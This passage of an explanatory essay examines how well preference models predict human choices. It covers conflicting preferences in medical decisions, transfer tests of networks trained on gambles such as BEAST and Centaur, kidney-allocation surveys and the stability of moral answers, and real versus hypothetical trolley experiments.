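The test can also count a relative's correct answer as an error. A daughter who has watched her father struggle for breath may know that he no longer wants what he wrote down two years ago, but if she says so, her answer will not match his written one. However, she is probably distressed herself, and Loewenstein suggests that people who feel a strong emotion tend to imagine that others share it, so her answer may reflect her own fear.

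Better labels are hard to get. Researchers could ask patients during illness, but only those who can still answer. They could also ask people who have recovered from incapacity what they would have wanted, but this leaves out everyone who died. If people who refused treatment were more likely to die, the survivors' answers will make treatment look more popular than it was.

### Which preference should count

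When a person's preferences conflict, a doctor could follow the earlier calm preference, the present one, or the one the person endorses afterwards.

The case for following the earlier preference is that the person formed it with time to think and with all their concerns in view. Loewenstein argues that intense pain or craving crowds out almost every other goal, and that people often know at the time that they are acting against their own interests. Interrogators exploit this when they use hunger and lack of sleep to extract confessions. Few people would say that a prisoner who trades years of freedom for an hour's sleep has revealed his true priorities. People also guard against such moments in advance, for example by putting an alarm clock across the room.

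People who are calm can underestimate pain they are not feeling, so refusing anaesthesia is easy a month before labour. They can also overestimate how bad life with a lasting illness would be. Halpern and Arnold (2008), in *Affective Forecasting*, cite psychological research showing that people underrate their ability to adapt to adversity. Someone who writes at 50 that life in a wheelchair would not be worth living may find that it is when they need one at 70. Halpern and Arnold note that there was no direct research on how accurately patients predict their own well-being, so the size of the error in medical decisions was unknown.

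A woman who asks for anaesthesia in labour knows more about the pain than she did when she wrote her birth plan, and she is the one who has to bear it. Loewenstein himself says that taking painkillers when in pain makes good sense. Refusing her because of an earlier, non-binding statement would give her past self authority over her present body. I find this argument for following the present preference hard to reject when the choice is reversible and the person understands her situation.

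The same argument is much weaker for an irreversible choice made in a state that may pass. The ratings collected by Chochinov and colleagues could move by a third of the scale within half a day. If a patient in acute distress refuses a treatment that is keeping him alive and the doctors comply at once, he has no chance to change his mind. Doctors can often treat his pain, breathlessness or depression first and then ask again. If he still refuses after his symptoms ease, his refusal deserves more weight. But some patients never get that relief, and discounting every wish formed in suffering would leave those who suffer most without a say in their treatment.

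Someone looking back has experienced both states, so they can compare them better than the calm planner or the patient in pain can. In *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper on how AI systems influence what people want, Kanwal and Tran (2026) give this kind of judgement an important role, arguing that changes in a person's values should be ones the person endorses on reflection. In the childbirth study, this test would tend to favour the original plans, since the women had moved back towards them a month after the birth.

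But Loewenstein also proposes that people gradually forget how strongly pain influenced them. A month after giving birth, the women were calm again and may have underestimated the pain, just as they had beforehand. What happens to a person can also shape how she later judges the choice. Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that people may adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances. If a patient would come to approve of whichever treatment she received, her later approval gives no reason to choose one over the other. Her approval also comes too late to guide the decision, so a model would have to predict it from other people's experience.

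An unconscious patient cannot state a preference and may never be able to again. An earlier statement is then often the best evidence of what the patient would want now. It should count for more if the patient repeated it during the illness, and for less if they made it years earlier in good health.

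## Neural networks trained on thousands of gambles and tested on other data

A model that matches what one group of patients said may still fail with other patients, or when another hospital asks the questions. A transfer test checks for this by scoring a fitted model on data gathered separately from its training data. Gambles for money suit such tests well because researchers have collected enough of these choices to train neural networks. Most of the evidence so far was about how people choose, while transfer tests give direct evidence about models. However, the models here predict choices in psychology experiments and do not score chat replies.

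### Three collections of gambles

In 2015 and 2018, researchers at two Israeli universities ran competitions to predict how people choose between lotteries. The data for the 2015 competition, CPC15, came from 446 students and covered 150 problems. Each student faced 30 problems and chose 25 times in each one. After the first five choices in a problem, the screen began to show what both options had paid. Each student received an attendance fee plus the result of one randomly drawn choice, for a total of 45 shekels (roughly $12) on average and 144 at most. The data for the 2018 competition, CPC18, contain the same 150 problems and 120 new ones, and participants earned 40 shekels on average.

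These collections are small for machine learning. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) introduced a much larger one, choices13k. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, answered its 13,006 problems, with an average of 16 workers per problem. A worker completed 20 problems for $0.75 plus a bonus of 10% of one randomly drawn result, or no bonus if that result was a loss.

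That last rule weakens the data on losses. For example, a worker might choose between a certain $0 and an even chance of winning or losing $100. As described, the gamble pays nothing on average. But a win would add $10 to the worker's pay and a loss would take nothing away, so the gamble is worth $5 on average and carries no risk. Many workers probably treated the losses as real anyway, but a model trained on choices13k has still learned little about how people behave when they can actually lose money.

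### From the laboratory to the internet

The competitions score models by mean squared error. A model predicts the share of people who will choose an option, and its error is the average squared difference between the predicted and observed shares. The errors given here are multiplied by 100, so a model off by 10 percentage points on every problem has an error of 1, and one off by 20 points has an error of 4.

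In 2024, another research team fitted models to each collection and tested them on the others. A neural network tuned on CPC15 had an error of 0.53 on CPC15 problems it had not seen, or a typical miss of about 7 points. Its error on the choices13k test problems was 2.77, or about 17 points.

Part of this increase is unrelated to preferences. When only about 16 people answer a problem, the observed share is imprecise, so even a perfect model would miss it by a few points. Bourgin and colleagues reached an error of 0.91 with a network trained directly on choices13k. That is a fairer benchmark for the 2.77 than 0.53 is, but the gap is still large.

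Networks trained on choices13k, the bigger collection, still predicted the laboratory choices worse than they predicted other online choices. Some of them transferred less well than a random forest, a simpler method that averages the predictions of many decision trees. On average, models of all kinds had errors 0.73 higher on test problems from the other two collections than on those from the collection they were trained on.

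Coverage shift is an unlikely explanation, because Bourgin and colleagues drew the choices13k problems from the same space of problems as the CPC15 organisers. The people answering them behaved differently. Machine-learning researchers call this systematic difference between collections dataset bias. Researchers cannot detect it with a standard held-out test, because the held-out problems come from the same collection as the training problems.

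### Guessers and noisy choosers

To find out how the two groups differed, the team compared the predictions that a network tuned on CPC15 and one trained on choices13k made for the same problems. The raw prizes and probabilities explained little of the difference between the predictions. Measures of how much better one option was than the other, combined with other features from psychological research, explained about half of it.

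The pattern was clearest in problems where one option stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any sum and a better chance of reaching some. For example, suppose option A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, and option B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. A dominates because it gives a better chance of at least $14, an equal chance of at least $90 and a better chance of $96, though B's $90 prize may make it look attractive. In the laboratory, between 84% and 100% of students chose the dominant option in nearly all such problems. Online, the share was between 62% and 97%.

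The team suspected that the online workers had broadly the same preferences as the students but chose less reliably. They tested this by adding two kinds of noise to the network tuned on CPC15. Some workers guess at random, and the others choose as the students did but with lower choice consistency. If the network predicts that a share p of students will choose an option, the expected share of workers is

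q = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 / (1 + e^(−0.624 L)), where L = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fitted figures imply that 27.6% of the workers guessed. The multiplier of 0.624 plays the same role as β in the Bradley–Terry formula, pulling the other workers' choices towards 50%. With both effects, a laboratory share of 95% becomes 76% online, 73% becomes 61%, and 50% is unchanged.

These two adjustments reduced the network's error on the choices13k training problems from 2.69 to 1.49, closing more than half of the gap between it and the networks trained on choices13k. The adjustments also raised its error on CPC15 by about 1, as expected if the students were choosing more carefully.

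Noise of this kind can never change which option most people choose, so much of the gap comes from the laboratory model being overconfident even though it correctly predicted the majority choice. The rest could come from real differences in preference or from more complicated noise. For instance, workers may guess more often on problems that are tedious to read.

The cause of the noise is unclear. In one earlier comparison, online workers did better than laboratory participants on a check of whether they had read the instructions, despite their reputation for inattention. The students in Israel had more rounds of feedback to learn from and more money at stake. The higher stakes might have made them more careful, but the two groups also differed in country, background and surroundings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pay.

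Whether a model should include this noise depends on its purpose. A company needs it to forecast what online workers will click, but a financial adviser has no reason to recommend a dominated lottery just because hurried people choose it a quarter of the time.

### What a psychological model adds

Before tuning the network on human choices from CPC15, its builders trained it to imitate BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological model of how people choose between lotteries. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, a 2025 paper that extends this approach to gambles described in words, reports that BEAST captures 14 known departures from rational choice and has won two prediction competitions.

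In BEAST, a simulated person chooses lottery A over lottery B if

(difference in expected value) + (difference in imagined results) + random error > 0

The imagined results come from mentally playing each lottery a few times. Under the standard settings listed in *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), each simulated person imagines one to three plays. They may imagine the plays without bias, assume the worst outcome, treat all outcomes as equally likely, or notice only whether a result is a gain or a loss. The model's prediction is the share of a large simulated population that chooses each option.

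For example, people might choose between a certain $3 and an 80% chance of $4, which is worth $3.20 on average. Someone who assumes the worst compares $3 with nothing and leans towards the sure money. Someone who treats the gamble's two outcomes as equally likely does too, because $4 and $0 then average $2. But someone who imagines a single unbiased play has an 80% chance of imagining a win. BEAST therefore predicts that people will disagree, without assuming a distorted probability curve for any of them.

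Bourgin and colleagues used BEAST to make up for the shortage of human data. They generated about 100,000 new problems, recorded BEAST's prediction for each, and trained a network to reproduce those predictions. Then they adjusted the network very slightly using the human choices from CPC15. The table compares this network with other methods on the competition's test problems.

| Method | Error on CPC15 test problems |
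| --- | --- |
| Neural network, given only the lotteries | 7.39 |
| Random forest, given only the lotteries | 6.13 |
| BEAST alone | 0.99 |
| Random forest, also given features based on BEAST | 0.87 |
| Combination of methods, also given BEAST's prediction | 0.70 |
| Neural network trained on BEAST, then on human choices | 0.53 |

In choices13k, the advantage of starting from BEAST, a theory of how people choose between gambles, shrinks as the human data grow. With 1% of the training data, roughly 100 problems, the error was 1.6 for a network that had first learned to imitate BEAST and 3.9 for one that had not, because the second network had too few examples to find the pattern without the theory. With all the data, the errors were 0.945 and 0.947. For ordinary gambles, theory is a substitute for data, and enough data makes it nearly redundant. Data on choices made in severe pain or over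 a year's income are scarce, so predicting those choices is much more like the case with 100 problems.

The 2018 competition gave similar evidence. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports that rival teams entered 20 models to predict choices in 60 unseen problems. The winner used gradient boosting, which builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs included BEAST's final prediction and separate measures of the tendencies that BEAST combines. Plonsky and colleagues measured accuracy as the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored 24, and the best model without machine learning scored 23. The only entry without behavioural theory scored 15 and came sixteenth.

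After the competition, removing BEAST's prediction from the winner's inputs lowered its accuracy, even though the measures of BEAST's component tendencies were kept. A learning algorithm apparently cannot learn how the tendencies combine from only 210 training problems. When it is given BEAST's prediction as a rough answer, it has to learn only where that prediction is wrong.

The choice of theory also affects prediction error. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky designed prospect theory for problems with known odds and no feedback. On 48 unseen problems of this kind, BEAST had an error of 1.00, compared with 1.98 for the best version of prospect theory. Plonsky and colleagues suspect that prospect theory does worse because it assumes people understand and believe the odds they read. But neither theory is better in every setting. A later comparison found that prospect theory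 does well on problems that researchers craft by hand, while BEAST matches or beats it on randomly generated problems and new decision-makers.

In the final version of the paper, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) call the winning hybrid BEAST-GB. On two large datasets, it predicted choices more accurately than dozens of behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. They also report that it generalises robustly to new experimental settings, and does so better than direct empirical generalisation, which uses people's choices in one setting to predict choices in another. This is the most encouraging transfer result for gambles, because the earlier networks had predicted poorly when the setting changed, but the new settings were still experiments in which people choose between lotteries.

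### A language model trained on 160 experiments

BEAST-GB works only on lotteries described in numbers. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, which takes a written transcript of almost any psychology experiment and predicts what the participant will do next. Its developers started with Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model from Meta, and trained it further on a collection called Psych-101. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments on gambling, memory, learning and other subjects. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, and the developers trained Centaur to predict only that person's responses.

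In its developers' tests, Centaur predicted the choices of participants kept out of its training data better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. It also predicted behaviour well in several kinds of task it had not been trained on. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a later study by many of the same researchers, which again found that Centaur agreed with human behaviour much more closely on new tasks. The study also found that training a language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at simulating people.

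*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) shows that predicting new participants in a familiar experiment is much easier than predicting behaviour in a new experiment. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and scored them with the same logarithmic penalty used to train reward models. Size hardly mattered on new participants. The eight models in their main group had average penalties between 0.51 and 0.54, and with suitable training settings a model less than a hundredth the size of Centaur could match it. On eighteen experiments from outside Psych-101, the same eight models had penalties between 0.79 and 1.03, and larger models did clearly better.

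All fourteen models beat the best language model without this training on familiar experiments, but only three did on new ones. The comparison puts the smallest models at a disadvantage, because that language model had 14 billion parameters, as many as the largest of the fourteen. Even so, a good score on Psych-101 is evidently a poor guide to how a model will do elsewhere. Oh and Gobet also found that adding more participants from the same experiments brought diminishing gains, and they suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more.

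Unlike the networks trained on gambles, which predict only what share of people will choose an option, Centaur can use a person's earlier choices in the session to predict their next one. If someone has turned down ten good bets in a row, Centaur could in principle predict that they will turn down the next, even without data on whether they are frightened or just careful. Recent choices might therefore partly make up for the missing record of a person's emotional state.

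But a model can look better than it is when it relies on past choices. Musslick and colleagues (2025) distinguish between predicting someone's next choice from their previous ones and producing a realistic series of choices unaided. In a task where one of two options pays better until, without warning, the other does, people might switch options on only 10% of trials. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would then be right 90% of the time. If it had to make its own choices, though, it would pick one option and never switch, even after the other option became the better one. A patient deciding whether to have an operation usually makes that choice once, so a model has no series of similar choices to predict from.

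### What Centaur uses to make its predictions

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) argue that Centaur has a fundamental limitation in understanding instructions. They altered the transcripts of four experiments, for example by removing the instructions or leaving only the choices. If Centaur relied mainly on patterns in past choices, changing the task should barely affect its predictions. According to Oh and Gobet, this and a similar study raised the worry that most of Centaur's accuracy survives such cuts.

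In response, they removed different parts of the transcripts across a much larger set of experiments, using eight of their own models. They measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained:

R = (ln k − penalty with the altered transcript) / (ln k − penalty with the full transcript)

Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the penalty for guessing, which is 0.69 with two options. If a model's penalty is 0.50 with the full transcript and 0.53 without the instructions, R is 0.84, so the model keeps 84% of its advantage over guessing when the instructions are removed.

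The average result across 27 experiments was the same when Oh and Gobet removed only the instructions. When they also replaced the details of what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "some points", R fell to −0.12. With only the choices and a minimal list of allowed responses, R was −0.26. On average, past choices alone were not enough for accurate predictions, and the models depended heavily on the details of each trial.

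The negative values are a reason for some caution about the size of these effects. A model that lost useful information and adjusted for the loss would fall back to guessing, which gives an R of zero. These models did worse than guessing, probably because the altered transcripts were unlike anything in their training data. Some of the collapse in performance may therefore be due to the unfamiliar format rather than the lost information. The test also used smaller models related to Centaur, not Centaur itself.

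The small effect of removing the instructions matters a good deal for high-stakes choices, because experimenters often use the instructions to tell people whether the money is real and how much a point is worth. If a model's predictions depend little on that text, it may predict the same choices for pennies as for a month's income. The small effect is an average, though, and could be larger in some experiments. In many experiments the instructions add little to what the trials already show, so a model could predict well without them there and still respond to an important sentence about stakes elsewhere.

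Other critics accept that Centaur's predictions are accurate but object to calling it a model of the mind. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it predicts behaviour without proposing any mental mechanism, and could just as easily learn patterns that no human mind would produce. They also say it is unclear how far it generalises to unexpected situations. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, found that language models without Centaur's special training could match people's behaviour in a well-known learning task about as well as Centaur, given only a description of the task.

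Oh and Gobet concede much of this. They see such models as a way to estimate how predictable people's behaviour is in a given experiment, which tells psychologists how much their theories still have to explain. A model can be useful for that without working as a mind does. The objection is stronger when the model is used to predict choices in conditions that nobody has studied. Representing why people grow cautious over large sums gives a model some basis for predicting their caution over even larger ones. A model that has only learned which choices tend to follow which descriptions lacks this basis, although its prediction may still be right.

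*A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) describes CORE, a model with explicit mechanisms that two of Centaur's developers later built. CORE stores prediction errors in a series of memories that fade at different speeds. It predicted held-out choices better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies, with a tiny fraction of the parameters. However, CORE had trained on other sessions from the same experiments, and some of those experiments were probably new to Centaur.

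Binz and Schulz also used CORE to simulate experiments without showing it any human's choices, which is the harder test that Musslick recommends. It reproduced 50 of 67 published effects, including 9 of 13 on risky choices and choices between money now and later. One of the four it failed to reproduce was that people take fewer risks in a context designed to make them averse to losses than in one designed to make them seek gains. The experiment concerned ordinary laboratory choices, but this failure is a little worrying because a model of high-stakes choice would need to predict how context changes people's caution.

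### Prizes larger than any in the training data

These transfer tests changed the participants, the laboratory, the country or the task. None compared small stakes with life-changing ones, or calm people with frightened ones. The team that traced the noise in choices13k pointed out that all three collections of gambles involve very small sums, and questioned whether the models would transfer to larger sums.

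A model is likely to predict poorly outside the range of its training data. In *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026) studied a popular method in which researchers use a language model to convert texts into lists of numbers, then fit a regression from those numbers to people's responses. They found that the resulting models can make wildly inaccurate predictions outside the context of their training data, and sometimes reverse the true relationship. Standard validation did not detect the problem.

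The earlier example of a gamble for $10 and then $1,000 shows how this can happen. A model fitted only to small prizes predicted with near certainty that the person would take the larger gamble, but the person refused it. Testing the model on a random fifth of the small-prize problems would not reveal this error.

*Snake Oil or Panacea?* tests regression on text, so its results don't show that Centaur fails in the same way. Oh and Gobet cite the paper when they discuss the limits of their own models. They say it "remains untested" whether such models extrapolate reliably to outcomes more extreme than any in Psych-101.

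BEAST's formula shows more specifically what would go wrong with larger prizes. Suppose a simulated person's estimates favour option A by 4 shekels, and the random error has a standard deviation of 7. This person chooses A 72% of the time. If every prize is ten times as large, A leads by 40 shekels but the error stays the same, so the person chooses A almost every time. BEAST has no curve that makes each extra shekel matter less, so raising the stakes mainly makes its simulated choices more consistent, whereas Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious. The decision trees in BEAST-GB may not correct this, because they divide prizes into ranges learned from the training data and treat all prizes above the highest dividing line alike.

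The Nairobi experiment on the Allais paradox suggests how large such an error might be. If a model had perfectly learned how often the students chose each option when the real prizes were small, and made the same predictions for real prizes a hundred times as large, its error on the two questions would be 12.1. That is more than four times the 2.77 for the network trained on laboratory data and tested on internet data. The difference is large, but the exact ratio means little because researchers chose the two questions for producing a paradox, so they are not a fair sample of gambles.

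Researchers could run the missing test on an existing model, Centaur, provided that the Nairobi data were not part of its training. They could give it transcripts of the questions that state the size of the prize, whether it was real, and how it compared with the students' income. Each student who played for real money answered only one question, so Centaur could not base its predictions on that student's earlier choices. If its predictions barely differed between small and large real prizes, that would be strong evidence that it had not learned how stakes change people's choices.

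## Kidney allocation models and the stability of moral choices

In the gambles used for transfer tests, the person choosing also wins or loses. In kidney allocation studies, people choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and researchers use their answers to fit a model that could help allocate kidneys. Such a decision may put a patient's life at stake, but not the life of the person choosing.

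### From survey answers to a tie-breaking rule

Many people who need a kidney know someone who is willing to donate but is medically incompatible. In a kidney exchange, an algorithm chooses which of these patient-donor pairs should swap donors. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, developed a way to build people's moral judgements into that algorithm. They first asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers which patient attributes an allocation policy ought to consider. The most common answers were age, health-related behaviour such as drinking, and general health.

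Another 289 workers then chose between fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. These traits make eight possible patients, and every worker judged all 28 pairs. Each worker earned $1. They took seven minutes on average, or at most 15 seconds per pair.

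The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model in which each type of patient has a positive score p:

P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

This is the same rule as the logistic formula, with p equal to e^r. Suppose 100 people compare three patients, and 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. If a's score is set to 1, the best-fitting scores are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. The model then predicts 64%, 71% and 59%, which is close, but two adjustable scores can't match all three shares exactly.

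In the survey, the 30-year-old light drinker with no other illness had a score of 1. The same patient with skin cancer scored 0.236, a healthy 30-year-old heavy drinker 0.103, and a healthy 70-year-old light drinker 0.070. The first score is about four times the second, so the model predicts that 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second. Nobody asked participants how much more one life mattered, so the scores don't show that people think saving the first patient is four times as important.

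The algorithm uses these scores only to break ties. It first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the solutions that achieve this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. For example, one patient might have blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both. If the two competing patients are the healthy young heavy drinker and the healthy older light drinker, the heavy drinker gets the kidney because that patient has the higher score (0.103 versus 0.070).

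Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of matching. The algorithm matched about 62% of pairs with or without the scores, but the scores changed which patients it matched. Patients with the highest score found a match nearly twice as often as those with the lowest. The scores mostly affected pairs whose blood types make them hard to match, such as those with a type O patient. Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order hardly changed the results.

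Noisy answers do limited damage to this rule, because the order of the scores matters much more than their size, and lower choice consistency doesn't by itself change that order. The rule also gives no weight to minority preferences, however large the minority. The model predicts that 40% of people would choose the older light drinker over the young heavy drinker, yet the older patient loses every tie between them. A follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), points out that using a single set of scores for the whole population has this consequence.

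Freedman and colleagues present their method as a proof of concept and advise against using these weights in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff to take part, and the people making the judgements to have expert advice.

### The same two patients, up to ten times

Each worker in that survey judged each pair once, so the answers can't show whether the same person would choose differently a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues tested this with fewer than 50 people over ten sessions, and report in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) that answers were less stable when people found the comparison difficult. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026).

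Their participants attended up to five online sessions over as long as two weeks and made 60 comparisons in each. The descriptions of the patients gave eight features:

- number of dependent children
- years of life a transplant would add
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- number of past violent crimes
- level of obesity
- hours of work per week expected after the transplant
- years on the waiting list
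- chance of rejecting the kidney

Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time to make the repeats harder to recognise. In the two simplest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two with the most trade-offs, four features favoured each patient.

The results cover only the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. Those who dropped out may have been less committed to the task, in which case the figures understate how unstable a typical participant's choices are.

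Response stability is the share of a person's answers to a scenario that match that person's more common answer. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and least often in the two simplest scenarios. If these departures are independent, two answers from the same person to the same scenario would differ 11% to 32% of the time.

In the least stable scenario, the average participant departed from their usual answer 20% of the time, which is more than halfway from perfect stability to guessing. Someone who guessed every time would, on average, do so 34% of the time over six answers and 38% over ten. These rates are below 50% because the usual answer is whichever one the person happened to give more often.

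Answers also changed more often when a person's fitted model gave the two patients similar scores. Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is not just random noise because it depends on how difficult a person finds the choice. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts this pattern even for someone whose preferences never change. In that model, a person who scores one patient 2.75 points higher will choose the other 6% of the time, and 20% of the time if the difference is 1.39 points.

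People who took longer to answer made slightly less stable choices. This counts against haste as the main cause of instability, although people may take longer because they are torn.

### Changes in how people decide

To see whether people's way of deciding changed, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person's answers in each session. They used these models to predict 10,000 random comparisons and measured how far two sessions' models agreed beyond chance:

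model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.70. Model stability declined as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Sixty answers are not many for estimating eight weights, so a person's models would differ somewhat even if their values were fixed. But that error should not grow with the time between sessions, so the decline, though small, is better evidence of a change in how people decide than the changed answers are.

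The researchers then divided participants at the median of each measure. This gave 147 people who were stable on both measures, 153 who were unstable on both, and 104 who were unstable on only one. They tested how well three kinds of model predicted each group's choices. One was a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network scores each patient, and another was a neural network that predicts the choice directly. Both learned from 80% of one person's answers and predicted the rest. The third was GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, which they trained further on half of all participants' combined answers.

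The table shows how much higher the error rate was for people unstable on both measures than for the other groups, in percentage points.

| Model | Learned from | Compared with people stable on both measures | Compared with people unstable on one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bradley–Terry network | One person's answers | 16 | 11 |
| Direct prediction network | One person's answers | Similar to the above | 11 |
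| GPT-2 | Everyone's answers | 5 | 8 |

GPT-2 had the smallest gap between the most and least stable people, but only because it predicted the stable ones poorly. It had a higher error rate than the other two models in every group. It differs from them in both design and training data, so the comparison doesn't prove that pooling people's answers caused the errors. But *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024), an earlier study of kidney choices, also found that models of individuals predicted better than models of groups in two datasets.

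Some of the 16-point gap was unavoidable for any model. If the stable participants departed from their usual answers 5% of the time and the unstable ones 20%, a model that always predicted each person's usual answer would still have an error rate 15 points higher for the unstable group. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the models failed to track a change in anyone's values.

Keswani and colleagues measured how prediction errors changed over time by training a Bradley–Terry network on one session and testing it on the answers that followed, ten comparisons at a time. For people unstable on both measures, errors increased with distance from the training session when the network was trained on the first, third or fourth session. For the second session, the increase just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). The increases were smaller for the other groups. Constant noise would cause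 as many errors in the next session as in the final one, so something about these people's answers must have changed within two weeks.

People may have grown tired of the task and answered more carelessly without changing their moral views. That would make their later choices harder to predict from any earlier session. One way to check is to predict the fifth session from the fourth and, separately, from the first. Carelessness in the fifth session would make both predictions worse by a similar amount. If people had changed how much weight they gave to each feature, the prediction from the fourth session should be more accurate.

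### Noise, fatigue or a change of mind

The order of a person's answers can help separate wavering from a lasting change. A participant who chooses patient A five times and then patient B five times has probably changed their mind once. One who alternates between them may find the choice close. Both have a response stability of 50%, because the measure ignores order. Comparing the two answers within each session would also help. Someone who wavers will disagree with themselves as often within a session as between sessions, while someone who changed their mind between sessions will give the same answer twice in each session.

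Even a lasting change has more than one possible explanation. Participants who gave stable answers came to rely on fewer features over time. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have been tired and attended only to what they cared about most. If so, an AI system should arguably learn from their earlier answers, given when they were still considering every feature. But practice may also have helped them work out what matters to them, which would make the later answers the better guide. If a participant stops counting past violent crimes against a patient, her choices don't show whether she decided that a criminal record shouldn't affect who gets a kidney or just stopped reading that line.

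For people unstable on both measures, the researchers report large changes in the importance of different features, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and total change. This correlation is weaker evidence of real change than it looks, because the total adds up the changes between successive sessions. It can never fall, and it would rise even if all the changes came from estimation error.

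Psychologists who study other moral dilemmas have the same difficulty. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, consider a dilemma on which people split 50–50 between saving the larger group and doing nothing. This split would appear if everyone answered at random, or if everyone reasoned the same way and made mistakes half the time. Many researchers would instead conclude that half the participants reasoned about consequences and half followed a rule against killing.

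Interviews can supply some of the missing reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and other colleagues stressed to participants that kidney allocation is a matter of life and death. They asked each person to choose between patients in three comparisons, and to remember that they were also recommending a policy for future cases.

Simple preference models leave out much of what such a conversation can reveal. A weighted sum of features treats every additional child as equally important, but a person may care only about whether a patient has any children. The model also cannot record that someone was unsure, wanted a fact that was missing from the description, or would decide differently when choosing for one patient than when setting a general policy. In the larger study, participants who finished all five sessions described their strategy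 in writing and rated the features, but only once, at the end. Their accounts therefore don't explain why an answer changed between sessions.

### Shocking one mouse to spare five

Even stable survey answers might poorly predict what people do when someone will be harmed. Much research on moral choice uses versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) introduced a version that participants could believe was real.

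Each of 192 students in Belgium entered a laboratory with an electric shock machine connected to two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

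Of those who only imagined the choice, 66% said they would press the button, while 84% of those in the laboratory pressed it. A model fitted to the imagined choices would have correctly predicted that most people would press the button, but would have underestimated the share who did by 18 percentage points.

All the students had also rated solutions to ten hypothetical dilemmas. Among those who imagined the mice, each extra point of support for sacrificing one to save several, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of pressing the button by 2.14. In the laboratory, each point multiplied the odds by 1.35, which was not significantly different from no relationship. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behaviour. But the ratings did predict feelings about the real choice, with those who favoured the sacrifice reporting less doubt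 and discomfort.

The first result is more secure than the second. Judging by the reported test, the laboratory data are compatible with any multiplier from about 0.7 to 2.7, a range that includes the 2.14 from the imagined version. Evans and Brandt tested the difference between the two groups directly and found it was not significant. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets accept this finding and say their study was too small to settle the question.

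Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, reanalysed the data using the difference between each student's ratings of the two options. On this measure, hypothetical answers predicted the real choices slightly better, but the result still fell just short of significance (p = 0.077), and a Bayes factor of 0.95 favoured neither side. Bostyn and Roets object that subtracting one rating from the other discards information and treats the two ratings as equally important. On either analysis, the data can't show that hypothetical answers have no predictive value.

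It is also unclear how many students believed that shocks would come. On average, they said afterwards that they had been 55% sure none would. Some of this may be hindsight, since the timer had by then run out without a shock. Only 12 said they had been completely certain that none would come, and most reported feeling very uncomfortable. Excluding the sceptics did not change the results.

Real stakes do not always make people more willing to sacrifice one person for several. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, describe their earlier experiment with meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could click a switch so that one child, rather than five, lost a meal. Among British participants, 91% predicted that they would click it and 80% of those with a real choice did. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73% and 49%. Bostyn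 and Roets reply that the experiment supplied the meals, so the children gained overall, and that the children were far away. These differences might explain why the results conflict, but they mean that a developer can't correct hypothetical moral choices with one standard adjustment.

### Paying to spare a stranger

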